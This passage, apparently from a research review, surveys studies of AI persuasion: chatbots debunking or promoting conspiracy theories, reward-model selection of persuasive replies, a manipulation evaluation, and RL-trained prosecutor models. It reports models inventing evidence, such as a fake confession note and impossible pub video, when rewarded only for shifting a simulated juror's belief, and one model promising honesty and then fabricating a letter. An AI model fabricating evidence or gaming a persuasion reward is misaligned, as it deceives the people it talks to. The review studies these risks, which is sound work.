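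The tax column shows that this is a practical problem. Coppock chose it as a typical piece of political writing and says that it "lacks strong evidence for its claims", yet Democrats on the online panel moved towards its position. They may have learned something from it, such as that Paul's plan would close loopholes, but they can hardly have been responding to the strength of his evidence.

Flynn and Li, who summarized Wood and Porter's study for the Institute for Public Relations, suggest another explanation: most people avoid the mental effort of arguing against corrections. Someone who accepts a true correction to avoid that effort would presumably accept a false one as readily.

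Coppock's doctoral dissertation (2016) based its theory on a Bayesian model of how people process information. When he later circulated the book manuscript for discussion, he called one part "probably the shakiest", apparently the chapter on what parallel updating implies for such models. The direction in which people move is well established, but the reasoning behind it is not. To study that reasoning, experimenters have to vary the information itself.

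### Conversations without facts

Language models make it easier to change one part of an argument at a time. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their beliefs with GPT-4 Turbo, which presented evidence against each person's theory. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

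The same researchers then tested which part of the conversation was responsible. In *Just the facts* (2025), 1,297 people each had one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. Belief still fell when the researchers told people that the model would try to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, and when the model offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version with no detectable effect was one in which the model had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence. With roughly 160 people per version, the study could have missed a small effect there. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that politeness or fluent prose caused most of the drop in belief.

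It also made no significant difference whether people thought the facts came from an AI tool or a human expert. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by having 955 people talk to a model introduced as one or the other. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested two techniques that worry critics of political marketing, tailoring a message to the reader and drawing the reader into a discussion. They found that neither was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

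A source can be less persuasive when people have a reason to distrust it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the consensus among economists and was instructed not to fabricate evidence. It persuaded people less when they perceived it as politically biased. Their reaction is not necessarily irrational, because a biased source may well leave out inconvenient facts.

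*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, Nature, December 2025) reports the largest political test. Chatbots argued for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections, and participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, puts the shift in opinion in the United States at nearly four points. Science in Poland reports effects about three times as large in Canada and Poland. When the researchers prevented the chatbot from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

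On those figures, the Polish chatbot still moved people by two or three points without facts. That remaining shift wasn't necessarily irrational, because a voter can have good reasons to support a candidate that involve no statistics, such as sharing the candidate's values. According to Scientific American, the largest shift occurred among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. That resembles the pattern in the advertising archive, where facts about candidates seemed to help most when voters knew little about them.

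Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* concludes from this and a related study that chatbots persuade less through psychological manipulation than by accumulating fact-based claims. The experiments support the claim about facts better than the claim about manipulation. Banning facts removes both real evidence and the impression that the chatbot has evidence, so it would make the chatbot less persuasive to readers who weigh facts and also to readers who are merely impressed by them. Removing the facts can show that charm isn't enough, but it can't show whether people distinguish good evidence from bad.

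### One model, true and false conclusions

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this by varying whether a language model argued for the true or the false side. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating its truth between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. Its instructions allowed it to invent evidence for either side, except in the third experiment. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false.

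In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The second used the standard model, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models from four companies. The table shows the average change in belief and the share of the model's claims that were false when it promoted a theory. Another language model checked the claims against the web.

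| Model | Change when promoting | Change when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Truth had no consistent advantage when the models were free to lie. The first two experiments ruled out a large advantage. Debunking could have been at most about 1 point more effective than promotion in the first and 3.6 points in the second. People also rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger, at 4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84 for the debunking model in the first experiment.

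One possible reason is novelty. People in the first experiment said they heard more new information from the promoting model (6.15 out of 10, against 5.14). Most had probably already heard the official account of events, so the true case might have been stronger and still not shifted their beliefs any further. Even so, people who could reliably spot invented evidence would not have moved 12 or 13 points towards theories that were nearly all false.

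Debunking produced more very large changes than promotion did. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while promotion moved 7% that far. Costello and colleagues think truth may have an advantage in changes of this size. But the scale may explain part of the gap, because the average person started at 55, which leaves more room to fall than to rise.

### What an instruction to be accurate removes

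The instruction in the third experiment works somewhat like a logical check, but it constrains the writer instead of screening finished drafts. With that instruction, promotion lost about three fifths of its effect, while debunking worked about as well as before. People arguing for a true conclusion lose little persuasive power by being accurate.

Promotion was weaker partly because GPT-4o did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, promotion had only 64% of the effect it had with the standard model. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the model's failure to argue its assigned side, but by a rough calculation from their figures, this accounts for slightly less than half. The remainder comes from weaker arguments. They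 did not preregister this experiment, so its results are less secure than those of the other three.

The model's arguments were weaker even though it made about as many substantive factual claims per conversation as before (12.0, compared with 12.6), so people cannot have been responding only to the number of claims. The content of the claims also mattered. A persuader who can invent evidence can supply exactly the document or eyewitness that the theory lacks, and readers who take claims at face value will find that more convincing than a loosely related fact. This suggests that people weigh the content of apparent evidence, even when they fail to notice that it is fabricated.

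But the 64% also shows how much a check on individual statements would miss. The model could still select suggestive facts, omit their context, and combine true statements to imply something false, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. The drug advertisement that showed only a favorable trial worked the same way.

In the fourth experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same permission to invent evidence as the other models, but it usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief in that theory fell by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims in those conversations were false. This suggests that a model can check for false conclusions as well as false claims. By avoiding both, GPT-5.2 prevented much more than the accuracy instruction did.

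### Evidence that readers cannot check

Few people can check a dozen factual claims during a five- or ten-minute conversation, so it is sensible to believe specific claims from a source that is usually accurate. Costello and colleagues cite earlier research that found few falsehoods in chatbots' persuasive arguments. Trusting a chatbot misleads people when someone has instructed it to lie. Their mistake then reflects missing information at least as much as cognitive bias, because even a careful reader can't discount a lie without some sign that the claim is false.

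The consent form mentioned that information in the study might be inaccurate, but many participants probably paid little attention to it. A stronger warning came afterwards, when the researchers told everyone in the promotion group that the model may have used false information. In a second conversation, GPT-4o then rebutted its earlier false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after this correction, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, one participant put the chance that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior at 49% initially, 99% after the promotion, and 10% after the correction.

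In the fourth experiment, both groups received corrections, which reversed false beliefs but left the effect of debunking intact. Truth therefore had an advantage once someone checked the claims for the reader. The disclosure that the model might have lied came together with the rebuttal, so the experiment can't show whether the disclosure alone would have been enough. The corrections also came immediately, and people outside an experiment may never receive any.

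These experiments are evidence against the view that persuasion works mainly by bypassing thought. They are weaker evidence that selection would favor truth, because none of them tested many messages and selected the most persuasive. The results suggest that selecting messages only for belief change would usually favor those with the most convincing-looking evidence. Much of that evidence can be real if the conclusion is true, but a message selected to support a false conclusion would contain fabrications if nobody checked for them. If someone checked only individual statements, it would contain accurate facts selected in a misleading way.

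Selecting messages for people's willingness to post, rather than for private agreement, might favor truth more, because conspiracy theories would be harder to promote. In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promotion by Claude and Grok raised it by less than 9 points, and neither increase was statistically significant, even though both models had raised private belief by more than 20 points. People may be more careful when others can hold a false claim against them.

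## AI persuaders selected on measured attitude change in people

The experiments on belief updating show what moves people, but the researchers didn't use the results to choose better messages. Earlier work on AI persuasion, such as Anthropic's *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (2024), had measured how persuasive models were. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also trained a reward model on their measurements and used it to choose what people read next.

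The three studies recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Those in the treatment groups talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political stances, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. People rated their agreement with the stance from 0 to 100 before and after.

### Choosing replies by their predicted effect

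Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations to predict at each turn how persuasive the conversation would be. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted 12 replies at each turn (20 in the third study), and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. For comparison, the researchers also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

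They tried both methods on the 8-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1. Selection by the reward model increased attitude change by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller model went from shifting attitudes by about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Imitation added only 0.26 points, a difference that chance could easily produce. I suspect the gain was small partly because each conversation has a single listener, so the most persuasive ones will include many people who were easy to persuade, and a model learns little by copying what it said to them. The reward model learned from equally noisy outcomes, but its training data also included the conversations that failed.

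Selection added 1.15 fact-checkable claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Imitation raised that share by 4.89 points.

The extra claims probably explain only a small part of the gain from selection. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared different prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more attitude change. At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. Each claim may have a larger effect when a conversation contains few of them, as later results suggest, but a rough calculation that allows for this still attributes only about 30% of the gain to the extra claims.

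Some unmeasured feature of the replies must account for the rest. The reward model may have given higher scores to replies that answered what the person had just said, made better arguments with the same number of facts, or had a warmer or more confident tone. We therefore know least about the mechanism in the part of the study that selected directly on attitude change. Researchers could narrow down the explanation by rewriting the winning and losing replies from the same set of 12 in one style and showing both to new people.

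### Facts, stories and values

The prompts provide stronger evidence that information persuades, because the researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight. With the basic instruction, only to be as persuasive as possible, models produced 8.34 points of attitude change. With an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, they produced 10.60 points, 27% more.

No other strategy, including storytelling, did as well. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's views before arguing. Tailoring the conversation to each listener added only 0.43 points on average.

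These results show how the strategies work when language models carry them out. A chatbot has no personal experiences, so its stories may be less persuasive than a human canvasser's. But an optimizer that uses a language model can only choose among strategies the model can use, and of those tested here, it would have chosen to provide information.

Prompts that led models to make more claims also persuaded more, with a correlation of 0.77, although the 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across the three studies, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that the conditions produced, and for 75% among commercial models.

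### False claims as a by-product

Much of that information was wrong. A language model with web search rated 81% of the claims accurate overall, and its accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Accuracy was lower where persuasion was strongest. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt, of which 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts, of which 78% were accurate. Roughly, the information prompt gave people 16 true claims and 10 false ones per conversation, instead of at most eight true and two false.

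To test whether the falsehoods themselves made the messages more persuasive, the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information. The model became no more persuasive. Its effect fell by 0.73 points, which is within the range of chance. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Across all the conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that those with more false claims were not more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims. This suggests that models pushed to supply facts also produce some false ones, and that listeners respond to true and false claims in the same way.

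Falsehood mattered more in the conspiracy experiments, where telling a model to be accurate reduced its power to promote a theory by about three fifths. Plenty of true facts support each side of a dispute about housing or taxation, but few support a false account of an assassination.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive an AI could be if someone combined the best model, prompt, training method and form of personalization. They used machine learning to predict which combinations would persuade most, then measured the effect in conversations they had not used to make the prediction.

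| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

The last column implies about seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition. If a logical check deleted all seven and the model didn't replace them, the effect would fall by about 2 points, to around 14, at 0.30 points per claim. If the model replaced them with true claims, the effect might not fall at all. So on ordinary political questions, a check for false statements would make the optimized persuader more honest without making it much less persuasive.

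### Do people weigh the claims or count them?

The importance of information density seems to support the view that people respond to evidence. It could also reflect the shortcut that Petty and Cacioppo described in 1984, in which people assume a case is strong because it contains many arguments.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data on this. The study compared language models with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite competitive debaters who chose the issues and had weeks to prepare. The models shifted people's attitudes 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

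In a second study, some models had to write at the debaters' speed and keep their messages to about the same length. This cut the number of claims they made per conversation from about 37 to about 12, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. They were then only as persuasive as coached debaters.

Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Thirteen groups is a small sample for comparing these figures, but other results from the study are consistent with them. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones were, and the same was true for the feeling of having learned something. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied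 or made things up.

The finding shows that people can't detect falsehoods during a conversation. They may still weigh claims rather than just count them, since even a careful listener can't discount a fabricated statistic without a way to check it.

Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which of three explanations is right. Each claim might add a little to the case, a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that suits a particular listener, or people might treat the number of claims as a sign of strength. The second explanation is surprisingly plausible arithmetically. If each claim has a 5% chance of convincing a listener, the chance that at least one will do so is 46% with 12 claims and 85% with 37.

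Several other findings bear on the choice, though none settles it:

- When the researchers slowed the models down, listeners' ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. But somebody who used quantity as a cue would also report that the arguments had been strong.
- The number of claims was more closely associated with persuasion than the number of words. Listeners were therefore not responding to sheer length.
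- The conspiracy experiments remain the clearest sign that content matters as well as quantity, because the instruction to be accurate weakened promotion without much reducing the number of claims.

Attitudes that people form with little thought tend to fade sooner, so how long the effects lasted is another clue to how the models persuaded people. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The models' effect lasted at least as well as the humans', which one wouldn't expect if long lists of claims had simply overwhelmed people. But so little of either effect remained that I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison.

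An experimenter would have to vary the number of claims and their strength independently to tell whether people weigh claims or just count them. Adding ten weak claims to five strong ones should help very little if people weigh them, but nearly as much as adding ten strong claims if people count them.

Even people who weigh every claim may be swayed too much by the number of claims. A language model can find dozens in favor of almost any stance, so a long list is poor evidence that the stance is right. In the 2025 studies, the stances were politically balanced, and people moved 9.4 points on average towards whichever one the model defended. A rational audience with accurate beliefs would not have moved on average.

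The comparison is imperfect because agreeing with a policy differs from believing a fact. Some people may also have reported a change of view to please the researchers, although more than a third of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. Still, the most natural explanation is that people treated an advocate's selection as a fair sample of the evidence, the same mistake made by readers of the drug advertisement who ignored the unpublished trials. Even if each claim is a good reason, the claims together can then persuade people more than they should.

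The 2026 study also weakens the suspicion that AI models persuade better because of confident wording. In the quiz experiment from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, words such as "absolutely" appeared to account for about a fifth of Claude's lead. In the 2026 study, the models used fewer such words than the humans did. They also hedged less, but adjusting for all of these features did not reduce their advantage.

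### Where more information did not help

The information prompt has not outperformed other prompts for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same prompt in two experiments with 19,145 people. The issues were a $15 federal minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who took its side in the second experiment.

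| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The information prompt nearly halved GPT-5's effect. The older GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 points to 12.7, so the drop was probably not due to chance. The gains for Claude and Grok were much smaller in the first experiment, at less than a point each, and are less certain. The prompt had no advantage when results were pooled across models.

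To see why, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations on ten persuasion strategies. Citing named sources and numbers had no detectable association with attitude change. Calls to action, such as urging the listener to sign a petition or call a representative, had the strongest positive association, and GPT-5 used them unusually often under the plain prompt. Hedging and openly rebutting the listener were associated with less attitude change.

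If calls to action do persuade, they are a good candidate for a non-rational way to persuade, because a petition's existence has no bearing on whether the minimum wage should rise. But a chatbot is also more likely to suggest signing a petition once the listener has started to agree. Chen and colleagues did not assign the strategies at random, and they warn against treating the associations as causal.

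The two sets of results may be compatible. The chatbots in the second experiment wrote a median of 757 words per conversation, so people probably read many claims under either prompt. If each additional claim persuades less than the last, a prompt that replaces appeals to values and calls to action with more numbers could easily make the chatbot less persuasive. An optimizer would therefore select different strategies depending on what the model already does by default.

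Which messages get selected also depends on how persuasion is measured. In the last of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain concretely what donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21 pence relative to a control conversation, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. In Schwitzgebel's contest, naming the specific impact of a gift was also associated with larger donations. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which dense information was less effective at getting people to take political action. A campaign that selected on signatures or donations might end up with different messages from one that selected on attitudes.

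### Telling a model to manipulate

If manipulation persuades better than honest argument, a model instructed to manipulate should be more persuasive than one that isn't. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The conversations were about public policy, investments or nutritional supplements.

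Two groups of people talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal. In one group, the model was instructed to pursue that goal with specific manipulative tactics. In the other, it was instructed not to deceive people or invent information. A third group read one-sided information cards instead. The researchers looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, maligning other people, false promises and false urgency.

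In the policy conversations, a judge model found at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. Manipulative instructions did have some effect in the other two domains, where they strengthened more people's views about investments and led more people to switch their preferred supplement.

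In the policy conversations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the model's favor, while maligning others and casting doubt on the listener's environment were associated with more. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that there is "no clean mapping" from the frequency of manipulative tactics to their success.

The correlations may be misleading, because a model might appeal to guilt only when a listener resists. If they do reflect the tactics' effects, an optimizer would keep the manipulative tactics that worked and drop the rest, so it would drop appeals to guilt and favor maligning. The few tactics it kept could be strongly persuasive even if manipulation and persuasion are only weakly related on average.

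The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of persuasive features that both versions of the model shared. Both argued for one side, and the eight tactics didn't include a confident tone or an impressive number of claims. The experiment therefore shows that crude emotional pressure adds little to political persuasion by a capable model, but not how much of that persuasion was rational to begin with.

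### A weak search

Only the reward model in the 2025 studies selected individual replies for their effect on people, and it applied only weak selection. On the measure of selection strength that Gao and colleagues use, choosing among 12 replies scores about 1.6 and choosing among 20 scores about 2.0. The effect of these choices accumulates over seven turns, but each choice relied on an imperfect prediction of what would persuade.

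The candidate replies in each set also resembled one another because the same model wrote them all under the same prompt. The reward model could choose between a story and an argument full of statistics only if that prompt happened to produce both. Hackenburg and colleagues note that selecting across prompts would probably work better.

Commercial models' replies gave the reward model even less variation to select from. Using it produced no detectable gain in the second study and a gain of 0.80 points in the third, even though it had 20 replies to choose from in the third. The researchers suggest that these models' extensive training makes their replies more consistent. If the replies' effects are roughly normally distributed, the gains imply that the commercial models' replies in the third study varied only about 30% as much as the open models' replies, in ways the reward model could detect.

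On the same assumption, increasing the number of drafts from 12 to 400 would multiply the gain by only about 1.8. More varied drafts would probably increase it more, and would also create more chances to select unusual persuasive tactics.

The search for the best combination of model, prompt and training method covered more varied options, and its results were less benign. When the reward model selected replies, the open models' accuracy fell by about one percentage point for each point of persuasion gained. Between the average condition and the most persuasive ones, it fell by about two points for each point gained. These searches had different starting points and selected among different things, so they can't establish a trend. The accuracy figures also reflect falsehoods, which a fact-check could remove, and nobody has yet measured how the contribution of non-rational methods changes as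 messages are selected more intensively for their effect on real people.

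## Training runs against simulated audiences

A simulated audience replies within seconds, so researchers can train a persuader for hundreds of steps and watch its tactics change. Cheng and You trained a small model this way, but their debates were open-ended, which made it hard to tell real evidence from invented evidence.

### A prosecutor with a fixed case file

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using court records. The dataset contains 1,221 cases tried between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model plays the prosecutor, receives a fixed list of evidence, and has three rounds to argue for a conviction. Another plays a juror and reports after each round how likely the defendant is to be guilty. Any witness or document the prosecutor cites that isn't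 on the list is made up, so an auditor can count the fabrications.

The prosecutors were small Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues trained them on 1,121 of the cases and kept 100 for testing. The reward was the rise in the probability the juror assigned to guilt, plus a small bonus for using the right format. This is almost purely outcome-only reinforcement learning. The prompt told the prosecutor to "be honest about what you present", but the reward had no term for honesty.

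The researchers used a neutral juror, who started out 50% sure of guilt, and a stubborn one, who started at 10%. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model raised the stubborn juror's probability by an average of 49 percentage points. After 100 training steps, the average increase was 86 points out of a possible 90, which left the juror about 96% sure of guilt. The 8-billion-parameter model's average increase rose from 37 points to the same 86.

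Over those 100 steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The number of different kinds of misconduct per case grew much less, by a little more than a quarter, so training mainly intensified tactics the models already used. The increase in fabrication also carried over to two kinds of conversation unlike the training cases, one where a seller urged a buyer to view a house and one where a nutritionist advised a patient. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled in these conversations.

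In one trial, two men were charged with stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained 4-billion-parameter model first argued mostly from the real evidence, chiefly that a constable had found the clothes under a bed in a room that one defendant unlocked. The juror moved to 45% and complained that there was no eyewitness and no confession. In the next round, the model made up a handwritten note that read "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also made up surveillance video from a pub, which could not have existed because the trial was held no later than 1913.

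### Why the stubborn juror drew more fabrication

After 100 steps, the prosecutor trained against the neutral juror fabricated something in 73% of cases, and the one trained against the stubborn juror did so in nearly all of them. The difference may be partly due to how much each prosecutor has to gain. The neutral juror starts at 50%, which leaves only 0.5 to gain, and the real evidence may be enough to win most of that. The stubborn juror leaves 0.9, and it is instructed to require "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence" and to discount mere rhetoric. Once the prosecutor has used everything in the case file, only invented evidence can meet that standard.

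Dual-process theories suggest that a demanding audience pushes a search towards arguments. In a sense this audience did, because the search produced a message citing a signed confession, which would be an excellent argument, but no such confession existed.

The juror had little defense against such claims. According to its prompt, the prosecutor may reveal only part of the evidence, but what it does reveal "is always true". It was therefore reasonable for the juror to believe the note, much as people in the conspiracy experiments had no way to check a chatbot's claims during the conversation. The fabrications exploited a false assurance in the prompt and may not have exploited a cognitive bias. Lying might have worked much less well on a juror warned that prosecutors sometimes lie, but both jurors received the same assurance.

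Language models may also be too easy to persuade in general. Wei and colleagues cite a paper by Bozdag and colleagues (2026) titled *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs*. Even if they are, people may not share this weakness.

### Which tactics went with success

To find out which tactics the reward favored, Wei and colleagues sorted persuasive tactics into 42 kinds. They classed 31 as acceptable and 11 as misaligned, meaning they distort the facts or coerce the listener. They then collected 8,800 conversations with the stubborn juror, using prompts that gave no guidance on tactics, prescribed a single tactic, or listed all 42. For each tactic, they measured whether the juror ended up surer of guilt when the prosecutor used it. Before comparing tactics, they subtracted the average differences between cases, prompts, and models. They adjusted for cases because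 strong evidence can win a conviction with almost any tactic.

Three kinds of misconduct were among the tactics most strongly associated with success:

- False information, the category for fabricated evidence.
- Misrepresentation, which distorts an item that really is in the file.
- Belief coercion, which dictates the juror's conclusion, for example by announcing that the probability of guilt is now over 90%.

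Logical appeal also did well, and so did anchoring, which uses the first piece of information as a reference point. The reward therefore favored some good arguments along with the misconduct. Wei and colleagues conclude that training could favor whichever effective behavior was easiest to find.

Training can probably increase fabrication more easily than logical argument. The prosecutor can invent a confession as quickly as it can quote a real witness, but the case file contains a limited number of facts to reason from. Selecting for logical argument would also have changed little if most speeches already contained some before training.

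The correlations don't show that each tactic changed the juror's mind. The prosecutor sees the juror's stated probability after every round, so it might claim that guilt is 90% likely only once the juror is close to agreeing. In many of the conversations, the prosecutor was assigned a tactic, which could have served as an experiment. But the correlations are based on the tactics the auditor found in the speeches, and a prosecutor told to use one tactic may have used several.

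### Rules, examples and penalties

The simplest remedy is to put the rules in the prompt. A prompt that defined all 42 tactics and banned the 11 misaligned ones cut misaligned tactics per case by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one, before any reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 614 conversations free of misconduct. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini wrote those conversations, the reductions were 45.1% for the smaller model and 16.4% for the larger one.

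Most of this benefit disappeared once the models trained on belief shift, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat cleaner. One model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then presented a letter that did not exist. It said the letter was from a week before the assault but gave a date two days before. It also called the letter a threat by the defendant, although the words it quoted were a warning to him.

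Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of misaligned tactic that the auditor found, so using three kinds would cancel the largest possible gain from the stubborn juror. The table compares 200 steps of training with these penalties to 100 steps of training on belief shift alone.

| Training | Misaligned tactics, 4B | Misaligned tactics, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
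|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief shift only | up over 25% | up over 25% | +76% | +132% |
| Penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Penalty after GPT-5.4-mini examples | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

The comparison is rough because the penalized models were also prompted with the rules. On these figures, they kept between a fifth and two fifths of the gain in persuasion, so much of what the models gained by training on belief shift alone seems to have depended on conduct that the auditor would flag. Wei and colleagues report that the models trained with both examples and penalties achieved a balance between persuasion and misconduct comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

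The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than it reduced false or distorted claims, possibly because it was applied to fabrication only once per conversation, however many claims the prosecutor invented. A prosecutor that had already made up one witness could add five more without increasing the penalty.

The result also depends on the auditor, which was the same Qwen model that played the juror. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 conversations and agreed with 95% of them. But seeing the verdicts may have made the students more likely to agree, and the sample included no conversations from models trained on belief shift alone.

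### Recognizing a lie and refraining from it

A model that fabricates evidence may not recognize that it is doing so. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking models from training steps 0, 50 and 100 whether claims fabricated at each of those steps were facts about the case. Models from later in training were worse at recognizing any given set of fabrications, although the fabrications produced later were easier to recognize. The models also made more mistakes when they were put back in the middle of the trial than when they were asked outside it. Some of the fabrication was therefore closer to confusion than to deliberate deceit.

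An additional training objective for the prosecutor made the models almost perfect at spotting fabrications, but they used about as many misaligned tactics per case as before. Penalties reduced these tactics without improving detection much.

A model's ability to recognize a false claim makes little difference if it is still rewarded for making that claim. A logical check would remove the reward, but the study did not test one.

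### Tactics that the penalties ignored

Wei and colleagues class as acceptable many tactics that other researchers would call exploitation of biases. These include time pressure, artificial scarcity, appeals to guilt and fear, telling people what they already believe, and priming, which the paper defines as working through subtle and often unconscious cues. The penalties did not apply to any of these tactics, so a penalized model lies and bullies less but might still rely heavily on non-rational persuasion.

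The theft case partly illustrates this. A penalized model argued the case again without the note or the video, and the juror moved to 35% after the first round and 82% after the second, then voted to convict. The second speech contained no new evidence; it went back over the clothes under the bed, the defendants' denials, the locked room and a remark one defendant made on arrest. A juror who followed Bayes' rule, as its instructions require, should hardly have moved on hearing the same facts again, unless it had missed an inference that the second speech pointed out. Neither speech mentioned testimony from one defendant's wife that she had carried the bag into the front room herself, which might have helped the defense.

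This is a single example that the researchers chose, and the juror may have been erratic. But a check for invented evidence would miss tactics like repetition and omission. To measure how much these tactics contribute, someone could delete every unsupported claim from speeches written at steps 0, 50 and 100 and show the edited versions to new jurors. If the later speeches still persuaded better while using the same items from the file, training would have improved either their reasoning or their use of such tactics, and human readers could judge which.

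A designer can also make the simulated audience resist particular tactics. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) instructed their simulated listeners to hold their position more firmly when pressured, and to become permanently resistant to any strategy the persuader repeats more than twice without progress. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against these listeners, rewarding it after every turn as well as for the final decision. It won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn reward.

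That reward came from the listener model's answers to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the persuader had shown "genuine understanding" of the listener's worries. None of the questions covered whether the listener felt pressured or whether the persuader's claims were true. This kind of training may discourage nagging and encourage a convincing show of sympathy instead.

### Competing for simulated customers

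*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied three commercial and political tasks under much weaker selection. Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. The prompts told them to stay faithful to the source. For each of 1,024 training items per task, each model wrote two versions, and 20 fictional people played by GPT-4o-mini each chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice.

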